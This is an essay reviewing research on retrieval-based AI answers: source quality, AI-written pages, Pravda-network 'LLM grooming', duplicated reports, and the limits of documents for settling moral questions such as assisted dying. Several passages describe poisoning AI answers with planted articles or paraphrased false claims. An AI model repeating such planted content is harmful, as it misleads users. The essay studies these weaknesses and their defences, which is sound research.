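A high concentration score isn't necessarily bad, since a system that cited only excellent sites would also get one. The bigger concern is that, on average, about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish, and the search platform doesn't control what those sites accept. The check covered sites rather than individual pages, so it doesn't show how many of the cited pages came from ordinary users. A YouTube link, for example, may lead to a national broadcaster's video.

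### A concept that did not exist

Liu and colleagues then published articles about a concept they had made up. The articles contained markers (phrases and figures that appeared nowhere else), so the team could tell when an answer had drawn on them. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited the articles. The team ran the same test with an invented product and with an opinion question that people had already discussed widely.

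| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion question with existing coverage | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns include only answers given after a platform first cited the articles. Across all 1,004 answers on the three topics that week, 17.5 percent cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a marker.

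The invented concept had no competing pages, so any search engine would return the only pages that mentioned it, and citing them isn't necessarily a mistake. An answer warning that the concept appears only in a few recent posts would still count as citing them. The effect was much weaker for the opinion question, where the articles had to compete with existing pages, although the topics differed in other ways too. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim reliable control over arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations.

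The result holds for more than one invented term. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, nine produced at least one citation or marker. The team also deleted its original articles after 11 days, and several platforms were still citing them when measurements ended four days later. A false page may therefore keep appearing in AI answers for some time after its publisher withdraws it.

### Pages written by AI

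Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for AI-generated pages among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, taken from collections of real users' queries. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers' software could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified about 16 percent of these as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

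The share of AI-written pages was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. These figures seem to count pages as human-written when the software couldn't read them, which probably makes the figures too low compared with the overall 16 percent.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 200 human-written texts from before 2022 and 200 texts that they generated with recent models. It classified all 400 correctly. But it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, assuming all 105 were AI-generated. If it missed cited pages at the same rate and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 0.16 / 0.69 ≈ 23 percent. False alarms are unlikely to matter much, because a false-alarm rate above 1.5 percent is improbable given no errors on 200 human-written texts. However,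 texts from before 2022 don't test how the detector classifies an article that a person wrote and then had an AI tidy up.

AI-written pages can be accurate. The audit didn't check the flagged pages for accuracy, and some of them were in a US government archive of biomedical papers. A more basic worry is that a generated page may contain no evidence of its own. If a model wrote it by summarising other pages, citing it adds a source to the answer but gives the reader no more reason to believe the claim.

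### State propaganda among the citations

The best-known attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its main aim was apparently to get these articles into AI training data, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

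Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating each one several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 treated the claim as unverified or false, but about ten presented the Pravda site among "conflicting reports".

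The false confirmations and the Pravda links mostly came from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false confirmations and never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited one. So counting links to propaganda is a poor way to measure how often chatbots repeat it.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's one-third figure. They point out that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions and that it used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They object that it grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. These are good reasons not to read the figure as a rate for ordinary use.

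Maristany de las Casas (2025) used a broader definition in *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The investigation counted any source attributed to the Russian state, including the broadcasters RT and Sputnik. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek each answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and 18 percent of the 300 answers cited such a source. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

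The citation rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for slanted ones, and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a fixed view. These figures measure citations, not false claims, so they can't be compared with the 5 percent above. An answer about the obstacles to peace may properly cite a Russian ministry for Russia's position.

### Flooding or sparse coverage

One explanation for why propaganda sites get cited is that their networks flood the web. The other main explanation, which Alyukov and colleagues favour, is that the sites appear where there is a "data void", a subject on which reputable sources have published little, so the search returns whatever exists.

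None of the 96 answers to three well-known questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about narrower claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. This suggests that volume alone is not enough to get the sites cited.

That is good evidence that volume alone doesn't push propaganda into answers on every subject, but weaker evidence that sparse coverage is the whole explanation. Several of the narrow questions closely followed the content of Pravda stories, and retrievers rank close matches highly whether or not other coverage exists. There were also only three well-known questions. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that each chatbot determined whether to run a search, so some answers to those three may not have involved one.

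Data voids explain the ISD results less well. Reputable outlets have written extensively about NATO and the peace talks, yet chatbots cited Russian state sources on both. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may account for differences between topics, but the wording of the question probably explains more. For example, a request for examples of men being forced off the street into the Ukrainian army will match pages that allege it happens.

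Data voids can also be deliberate. Lawfare describes propagandists spreading a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up from the open web, and Riddle argues that sparse coverage is compatible with NewsGuard's findings. A fabricated event always starts out in a void, because no reputable outlet has reported something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, which isn't what one would expect from a campaign aimed at gaps in coverage. This is a reasonable point about the network's strategy, but a reader who asks about one of its fabricated stories faces the same risk whether or not the network targets gaps.

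On balance, sparse coverage explains the Pravda citations better than flooding does, but neither explains the citations of established state media very well. Coverage can also be sparse across an entire language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, and that retrieving from state media aimed at foreign audiences makes a system's answers differ more between languages. Language made little difference in the ISD test, but all five languages tested have large independent news industries.

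### Source ratings and trusted lists

Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block or label Russian state sources. Blocking works well against a known set of sites, such as the Pravda domains, but less well against a message that many kinds of sites carry.

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a blocklist of known propaganda sites identifies search results that support pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders read 2,183 documents in nine languages, drawn from search results from January 2024, and judged that 388 supported one of 20 recurring narratives. The blocklist caught 137 of these, or 35 percent. Only 43 percent of the documents it flagged supported the narrative in question. More than two-thirds of the supporting documents it missed were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

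One of the missed documents was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia hurt Europe more than Russia. A newspaper may legitimately print that opinion, and the coders judged whether a document supported a narrative, not whether it was false. A filter that caught every document supporting these narratives would therefore also remove some honest argument.

Blocklists can also miss articles reposted on other sites. In the ISD test, ChatGPT answered Italian, Spanish and German questions by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had republished. Site-wide ratings also can't separate good pages from bad ones on platforms where anyone can post, and many sites have no rating, as the audits of AI Overviews showed.

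A list of trusted publishers avoids most of these problems because someone has vetted every site on it. But the list may contain nothing relevant to an obscure question. The system then has to decline to answer, which Kalai and colleagues showed that models often fail to do. Trusted publishers also make mistakes, and even their accurate articles can be one-sided.

Labels showing who published each document might help, since models respond to them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's claim twice reversed the preference for the government source. Naming two users above a single copy of the claim had much less effect, so the models evidently responded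 more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Additional training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the bias by up to 79 percent in the one small model the researchers tried it on.

### When agreeing sources are copies

People often check a claim by looking for a second source, which is sensible if the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right four times out of five. If one source supports the claim, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If three independent sources support it, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. But if the other two copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, and more copies wouldn't change them.

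Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. The true share is higher because many copies were outside the sample.

They then showed four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true.

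| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, labelled as reprints of one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Llama and phi4 were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies, even when the label identified the copies as a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of zero was too low, because three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted a single report 64 percent of the time. With the label, it also rejected true claims about invented people. All four models are well behind the current ones, so the exact rates are dated.

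When a system does its own searching, copies of a claim can also keep it from finding the best source. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia corpus that still contained the page with the right answer. Search agents built on small open models then switched to the false answer on 58 to 73 percent of the questions they had previously got right.

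The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching early. In the three agents the team examined most closely, the share of searches that reached the right page fell from 53–72 percent with one copy to 20–31 percent with eight. When an agent did reach the page, eight copies misled it about as often as one. Copies of the true claim, by contrast, raised accuracy sharply.

Yang and colleagues trained agents to keep looking for the original source, which cut the rate of switching to about 30 percent. The agents could run only four searches and saw three passages per search. Current agents that open many pages would probably do better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them.

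Another remedy is to remove the copies before the model sees them. In tests by Metales and colleagues, software that compares wording linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that an AI had reworded. Comparing names, figures and quotations instead caught 91 percent of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. In a test on real articles with false claims inserted, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from roughly 60 percent to 9 percent for reprints and 14 percent for rewrites.

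The method caught only 17 percent of pairs in which journalists at two outlets had worked from the same source, because reporters usually add details of their own. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) addresses this case more directly by having a model judge trace each cited source to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the claim, and requiring at least two different roots. Two newspapers quoting the same press release would fail. The judge can trace a root only if the pages show where their information came from, and many don't. It also wouldn't necessarily catch outlets that coordinate on the same falsehood without copying each other, which Metales and colleagues describe as an open problem.

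## Whether documents can settle a moral question

Suppose a retrieval system has overcome every problem described so far. Its corpus is honest and up to date, its sources are independent, and its answers follow them exactly. A user in a country that bans assisted dying asks it whether assisted dying should be legal. (Here the term means that a doctor prescribes a lethal drug to a dying adult who asks for it and takes it without help.) The system retrieves four documents, all invented for this example:

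- A statute from a neighbouring country, which lets an adult ask for the prescription if two doctors expect death within six months.
- A mortality figure from that country's health ministry: 600 of last year's 60,000 deaths, or 1 percent, were assisted.
- An opinion poll from the user's own country, in which 65 percent of adults favour legalising the practice.
- An essay by an ethicist, who argues that competent adults are entitled to decide how their lives end, and that the law should therefore let doctors help them.

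The statute, the figure and the poll are accurate, and the essay fairly describes what its author thinks. Whether they answer the user's question depends on how a conclusion about what should be done can follow from them.

### Hume's observation

The classic text on this is Book III, Part I of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume complained that writers on morality would begin by reasoning in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to using "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses something new, he wanted them to explain how it could follow from statements that don't contain it.

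Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" as a point about logic. Logicians of Hume's day assumed that a valid argument can't have anything in its conclusion that its premises lack. The logician Arthur Prior later showed that this isn't strictly correct. For example, if assisted dying is legal next door, it follows that either it is legal next door or it ought to be legal here. That conclusion contains an "ought", but the argument's validity doesn't depend on it, because the argument would be just as valid with "ought to be compulsory here". Pigden's repaired version is that an argument's validity can't depend on an "ought" in the conclusion unless the premises contain one.

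Definitions don't get round this problem. As Pigden points out, "Fritz has no wife" doesn't follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logical form alone, but it does once we add what "bachelor" means. In the same way, if "murder" means wrongful killing, "assisted dying is wrong" follows from "assisted dying is murder". But then a document must establish that assisted dying is wrongful before it can establish that it is murder, and no coroner's report can establish that it is wrongful. Hume similarly says that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and you don't find the vice until you notice your own disapproval.

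That last remark is part of Hume's theory of what morality is, which people can reject while accepting the point about logic. Pigden argues that the logical point doesn't show that there are no moral truths. You also can't validly derive a substantive conclusion about giraffes from premises that don't mention them, but that is no reason to doubt that giraffes exist.

On Pigden's reading, Hume himself thought that natural facts make moral claims true. On this view, a trait is a virtue if people would approve of it when they were well informed and unbiased. If something like this is right, the question about assisted dying has a factual answer in principle. The four documents still wouldn't provide it, because the poll measured what people favour with the information and biases they have. The user would also need a reason to accept Hume's definition, which many philosophers reject.

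### Where the verdict enters

The poll leads to a verdict only with help:

1. Most adults here favour legalising assisted dying.
2. On questions like this, the law should follow the majority.
3. Therefore, assisted dying should be legal.

The poll supports the first line and has no bearing on the second. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, quotes Karl Popper making the same point about theft. Popper says it is a sociological fact that most people agree with the norm against stealing, but the norm itself is not a fact.

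Each of the other documents also needs a normative premise, and in each case people could reasonably hold a different one:

| Document | What it supports | A premise that leads to "yes" | A premise that stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Assisted dying is legal next door, within limits | We should adopt laws that similar countries have adopted | Another country's law is no guide to what ours should be |
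| Mortality figure | One death in a hundred there is assisted | The law should allow a rare practice that spares people suffering | The law should not let doctors help to end 600 lives a year |
| Poll | Most adults here favour legalising it | The law should follow the majority | Protection for dying people should not depend on a vote |
| Essay | Its author thinks adults are entitled to choose | Competent adults are entitled to decide how their lives end | Doctors should never help to end a life |

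The essay is the only one of the four documents that contains the premise needed for the verdict. If that premise is true, the verdict follows, but people disagree about whether it is true. Anyone who doubts the ministry's figure can recount the death certificates, but there is no similar check for the essay's premise. The system can establish that the ethicist holds the premise, and with one more search it could find a second ethicist who holds that doctors should never help to end a life.

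To choose between the two essays, the user needs a reason to prefer one premise to the other. The system might find a third essay that defends one of them, but that essay has premises of its own, which also need support. Eventually, the user or the model has to accept a premise because it seems right or because the arguments for it seem good. An essay can help by supplying good arguments, but then the arguments persuade the user, and the citation only shows where they came from.

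If an assistant is asked whether something should be legalised, answers "yes" and cites only a poll, its normative premise comes from elsewhere, such as its training, its developer's instructions or the wording of the question. The reader sees an accurate figure and a working link, but not the premise. The assistant could instead write, "If you think the law should follow majority opinion here, this poll favours legalising," which the reader could check in full.

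Facts can still settle many disagreements between people who share a moral premise. Two people might agree that assisted dying should be legal unless relatives often pressure patients, and disagree only about how often that happens. A good study of patients' reasons could end their disagreement, and a system that found it would be very useful to them.

### Weighing facts also takes norms

A critic might object that if documents can't settle moral questions because they need a norm from outside, they can't settle factual questions either. To conclude from a trial that a drug works, a reader needs norms such as "trust large randomised trials over anecdotes", and no trial result entails that norm. How much evidence is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A ministry might act on weak evidence that doctors are misjudging who has six months to live, because lives depend on it, but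 want much better evidence before redesigning a form.

A citation never settles a factual question by itself, because the reader also needs some reason to trust the source.

Moral questions are usually harder to settle from documents than factual ones. People on opposite sides of the assisted dying debate mostly read a mortality table the same way. Experience also sometimes corrects bad standards of evidence. A doctor who relies on anecdotes will prescribe drugs that don't work, and patients will fail to recover. Someone with a mistaken view of assisted dying gets no such signal. But this is a difference of degree, because a factual question can be nearly as hard to settle when experts weigh the same studies differently, as they might over aspartame and cancer.

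### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to refute the rule directly with a counterexample. It begins with a plain fact about what somebody said:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
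5. Jones ought to pay.

To get from the first line to the second, Searle adds the fact that, in English, saying these words under the right conditions counts as promising. He also adds that the conditions hold, so Jones and Smith are conscious and speak English, and Jones isn't joking, acting in a play or under hypnosis. The third line follows because promising is, by definition, taking on an obligation. The last two lines need the words "other things being equal", since Smith might release Jones from the promise or a more urgent duty might override it. Searle denies that these words hide a value judgement. He thinks the condition is met whenever nobody is actually prepared to give a reason why Jones shouldn't pay, as is often the case.

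If Searle is right, a document can sometimes settle what a person ought to do. A recording of Jones making a promise, together with some ordinary facts about the situation, would be enough to establish that he ought to keep it.

Critics have mostly focused on the word "promise". Flew argues that it combines a description with a norm, as "infidel" and "kulak" do. We can accept that a person meets all the factual conditions for being called an infidel and still refuse to condemn them. Similarly, an observer could report that Jones did what people who accept promising call "promising", without agreeing that he is bound by it. Flew admits that this would be an odd attitude, given how much social life depends on promises. But he thinks it shows that the norm enters when a speaker uses the word without that reservation. Sikora (1975) grants that a promise creates an obligation, but denies that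 purely factual grounds can establish that someone has made one.

Searle had already considered a similar objection. An anthropologist could go through all five lines and conclude only that "according to them he ought to pay". Searle replied that this second argument doesn't make the first one invalid.

That is logically fair, but retrieval can guarantee only conclusions like the anthropologist's, since "according to them" is the same reservation as the "According to P" in the test for support. If Flew is right, nothing in the document can justify dropping that reservation.

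Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's derivation works, but the dispute makes little difference to the question about assisted dying. Suppose a doctor has promised in an email to prescribe the drug to a dying patient. By Searle's argument, the email shows that the doctor ought to prescribe it, other things being equal. But if someone objects that helping people to die is wrong, Searle accepts that the objection has to be evaluated and that there is no set procedure for doing so. On a contested question, people on both sides have already given moral reasons of this kind.

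Searle also separates questions inside an institution, such as whether to keep a particular promise, from questions about the institution, such as whether to have promising at all. His derivation was never meant to answer the second kind, which includes whether the law should allow assisted dying.

### Questions inside an accepted code

A statute can settle many questions that arise under it. Suppose a patient in the neighbouring country has about eight months to live, and the doctor asks whether the law allows the prescription yet. It doesn't, because the limit is six months. "Allowed" is a normative word, but the answer follows from the text and the prognosis because the doctor is asking what the law permits, not whether the law is good. A lease can likewise settle whether a tenant has to repaint before moving out. Sliwa, in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, observes that philosophers who are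 troubled by taking someone's word on whether eating meat is wrong aren't at all troubled by doing so on the tax code.

Retrieval suits these questions well, and any accuracy that models gain from retrieved moral rules is accuracy in answering them. But a question's wording often doesn't show whether it is one of them. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that "should I do my homework?" can be about what you want, what your goals require or what the rules are. Similarly, someone who asks whether a doctor should agree to a parent's request to die might want to know the law, the medical profession's code or what is right. An assistant that looks up the statute may state the law correctly without answering what the person meant to ask.

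Codes also leave some cases undecided. If the statute required "unbearable suffering" instead of a six-month prognosis, a court could consult earlier rulings, but these might not settle a new case, and the judge would then have to decide how much suffering a person should have to bear. Two codes can conflict, for example if the statute permits something that the medical association forbids its members to do. Unless everyone accepts that one of the two takes priority, the doctor can't work out which to follow by reading both more carefully.

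### Words that both sides claim

Sometimes both sides of a moral dispute accept the same premise but disagree about what a word in it means. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying can agree that the law should respect the dignity of dying people. Oregon called its law the Death with Dignity Act. Opponents reply that every human life has dignity, however dependent on others the person becomes, and that a law like Oregon's implies otherwise. A dictionary definition of "dignity" won't do much to resolve this disagreement.

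In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people go on disputing how to use words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" without anyone being confused. He traced these disputes to the nature of the concepts. To apply one of them is to credit something with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and the standards can shift as circumstances change. Each side also knows that others reject its way of using the word.

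People could agree on every fact about a country, for instance, and still disagree about how democratic it is. One may care most about the majority's power to remove a government, another about equal access to office, and a third about citizens taking an active part in politics.

Gallie added two conditions to distinguish these cases from confusions in which people use one word for two different things. The rival users have to trace their concept back to an example they all admire, and their competition has to help preserve or develop what was good in it. Dignity, which wasn't among his main examples, meets the earlier conditions fairly well, but it is less clear that the two sides of the assisted dying debate have a common example in mind.

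A system that retrieves one definition of dignity and applies it to a case has taken a side in the dispute over what the word means, although each step looks like checking a fact. The dispute doesn't make every use of the word equally good, and Gallie thought a person could have sound reasons for moving from one use to another. His label "essentially contested" is also easy to overuse, because applying it amounts to predicting that the dispute will continue, and documents that disagree today are only modest evidence for that.

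### Taking an ethicist's word for it

People accept most of what they know on someone else's word. If the ethicist is reliable, the user could perhaps accept the essay's conclusion in the same way, without weighing the premises. Philosophers call this the problem of moral testimony.

A standard example comes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* starts from Sarah McGrath's claim that moral deference is problematic in a way that ordinary deference isn't. Nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word that animals can suffer. McGrath thinks this difference is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts that are hard to discover, because in science and geography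 we readily defer to people who are better placed to know.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the unease by distinguishing knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. To understand why, a person must be able to follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. These abilities are hard to learn from being told a verdict. Someone who knows only that eating meat is wrong may have no idea what to think about oysters, and if they give up meat, they won't be doing it for the reasons that make it right. Hills allows that deference is sometimes acceptable, because some people's moral judgement is so poor that they would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

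*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral testimony in general. In one of Sliwa's examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to pay more than Sara's. They know that their interests might bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with that, and most readers will probably agree. She adds that some people are better at recognising unfairness because they have had more practice, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

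Sliwa thinks the troubling cases have other things wrong with them. In one, a man at a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it means ruining an expensive suit. We are disturbed that he doesn't already know. In other cases, the person seems to be avoiding responsibility. Eleanor's mistake is to expect a reliable answer from anyone on a question that divides informed people, which would be just as much of a mistake if the question weren't a moral one.

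Other philosophers have taken positions between these two. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease as suspicion of deferring to an equal, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the main arguments against moral testimony, including the argument from understanding, but thinks other grounds support a moderate form of the doubt.

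Hills's and Sliwa's views lead to much the same advice on assisted dying. Hills would want the user to understand the reasons, and Sliwa's defence doesn't extend to accepting a verdict on a question this controversial. They differ more over everyday problems like the wedding, where Sliwa would be happy for the couple to accept a good adviser's answer. It is less clear whether an AI system could be that adviser, because Tom and Sara have presumably watched their friend handle such problems well for years, and few users have comparable evidence about an assistant.

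Retrieval does have one clear advantage over a bare verdict: an answer can explain the ethicist's argument and link to the essay, so the user can examine the reasoning. Hills's doubts concern what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim without supporting reasons. She does not object to advice that the listener examines critically.

### Agreement among experts and among everyone else

Suppose a search returns twenty essays by ethicists, all of which favour legalising assisted dying. Agreement among experts is good evidence about medicine or the climate. Anyone who thinks there are moral truths should presumably give some weight to agreement among ethicists too.

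How much weight agreement among ethicists deserves depends on how reliable they are and how independently they reached their views, as with the news reports earlier. We can measure a weather forecaster's reliability by checking whether it rained, but we have no comparable test for ethicists, and Hills notes that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts. We can still judge their reliability indirectly, by checking whether they know the relevant facts, reason consistently and have nothing to gain from the conclusion. If ethicists who do well on all of these start from different traditions and still converge, it would be unreasonable to ignore their agreement. Twenty essays by former students of one professor would be much weaker evidence, even though a retriever might rank them all highly.

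Informed people haven't converged on assisted dying, so this argument doesn't help either side. The user's country also can't simply choose the cautious option, because keeping the ban may condemn people to suffer and lifting it may put vulnerable patients at risk. By contrast, someone who is unsure about eating meat can skip it, since hardly anyone thinks it wrong to eat vegetables.

Many moral questions, however, aren't contested. Hume's example is the killing of a parent, which he describes as a crime "acknowledged by all mankind", so philosophers argue only about how we recognise the guilt. A description of the killing still doesn't entail that it was wrong, but practically every reader already accepts the missing premise, so leaving it out misleads nobody. An assistant can therefore state plainly that slavery was wrong. It would mislead people far more by presenting this as one view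 among several. Hume's point doesn't support neutrality on every moral question, and how evenly an assistant should treat rival views on the contested ones is a separate matter.

### From what people say to what is right

Widespread agreement can also be badly wrong. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that one age may universally believe something a later age finds absurd. They use it to criticise Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. For example, it labelled killing a bear to save your child "okay" and killing one to please your child "bad".

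Delphi's developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, largely from crowd-workers, many of whom were commenting on situations taken from Reddit. Although Delphi didn't retrieve documents, it presented people's opinions as moral verdicts, as a search assistant does when it reads a poll or a forum and states what is right. Talat and colleagues argue that such a model can at best give the answers you would get by polling the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. Where information about those people was available, most were white and American. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi's answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups who had labelled the data.

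Averaging opinions works for some questions. At a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues reply that anyone can check an ox's weight, but morality has nothing comparable to check against. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe. They also think that a society forms its ethics through debate and dissent, and that a machine issuing verdicts from past opinions cuts this process short, which they call "populism without democracy".

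Getting from "most people judge this wrong" to "this is wrong" requires the premise that most people are right, which data on their judgements can't establish. That criticism is enough. The argument doesn't need the further claim that moral questions have no single right answer, which is disputed and which Hume, on Pigden's reading, would have rejected. That claim is also slightly at odds with saying that the majority is wrong about the Roma, which suggests a standard that doesn't depend on what people think.

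*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Delphi's developers, answers an earlier version of the criticism. It points out that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views country by country since 1981, and that the social scientists who run it don't endorse those views. The comparison shows that moral opinion can be reported without preaching, but it doesn't fit Delphi very well. The survey reports what share of people in a country gave each answer, while Delphi answered "It's wrong" without mentioning who thinks so. The developers recognised the risk that people would treat such a system as a moral authority, and they warned users that it was only for research. A search assistant can avoid the problem fairly easily by keeping the attribution, as in "65 percent of adults in this poll favour legalising assisted dying."

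Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how researchers test the moral reasoning of language models, make the distinction precise. One task is to predict

P(j | q, π),

the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a moral question q. The other starts from a moral theory T. The model has to produce a judgement j together with a justification r, and r has to be a valid derivation of j from the principles of T and the morally relevant features of the case.

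A model that can predict public opinion can't necessarily reason from a moral theory, or vice versa. It could predict the 65 percent in the poll exactly without being able to construct a moral argument. Another model could correctly derive "keep the ban" from a theory that forbids doctors from ever helping to end a life, even though most people disagree with that conclusion.

Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often test the first ability but report their results as if they had tested the second. Some use questionnaires that measure how much a person or model cares about values like harm and fairness. But a utilitarian, who adds up harms and benefits across everyone affected, and a follower of Kant, who thinks it is always wrong to use a person merely as a means, both care about harm and can still reach opposite verdicts on the same case. A high score for caring about harm therefore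 doesn't show which verdict a model would reach or whether it could defend one.

As a remedy, they propose that experts write down, in a standard form, what the main moral theories require, so that researchers can check a model's derivations. A retrieval system could also use this collection to answer questions within a moral theory, much as it answers questions about a statute. But even a model that did both tasks perfectly would not settle whether assisted dying should be legal, because the definition takes the theory T as given, and the user would still have to decide which theory to accept.

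They also warn that no general method exists for identifying the morally relevant features of a new situation. A retrieval system does part of this work when it decides what to search for, before it applies any theory. If an assistant doesn't ask whether poor patients choose assisted dying more often than rich ones, it won't look for the relevant study, and even a flawless derivation will leave the issue out.

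## Experiments with retrieved moral rules

A system can look up moral rules as well as facts. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, call this "normative RAG" and argue that it suits ethical questions better than further training does. Ethical standards differ between communities, depend on context and change over time, so training can't capture them all. Retraining a model every time they change is inefficient and may damage its other abilities. If the rules are in a searchable collection, an operator can revise them, or swap in another community's, without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues made the same argument about facts that change, such as who holds an office, and it is just as reasonable for social norms such as table manners.

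### Matching a story to a rule

Han and colleagues used 1,466 stories from Scruples, a collection of personal dilemmas from Reddit, and 1,818 from NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries. Each story comes with one matching "rule of thumb", such as "you should consult your partner about major decisions". The system has to find a suitable rule and then judge whether the person in the story acted acceptably.

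Finding the rule is harder than finding a fact. A factual question usually shares names or other key terms with the page that answers it, while a story about a secretly booked holiday may share few words with the rule about consulting your partner. Han and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o-mini rewrite both the story and the rule as a situation and a behaviour. A long story about a bad friendship becomes a situation (a friend keeps treating you disrespectfully) and a behaviour (you avoid the friend). The matching rule has the same situation and a similar behaviour (you distance yourself). The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that an action gets its meaning from its context. Refusing a request can be fine in one setting and rude in another.

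Retrieval then runs as usual, but on the rewritten texts. The generator receives the original story with the top rules and outputs a one-word verdict.

The rewriting raised recall at 10, here the share of stories whose matching rule was among the top ten, from 49 to 66 percent on Scruples and from 71 to 91 percent on NormAd. On Scruples, rewriting only the stories gave almost the same result (65 percent), so most of the benefit came from removing incidental detail.

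Accuracy rose as well. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two of the three models tested.

| Rules given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B, Scruples | GPT-4o-mini, Scruples | Qwen2.5-7B, NormAd | GPT-4o-mini, NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| One retrieved rule | 67.9 | 71.8 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
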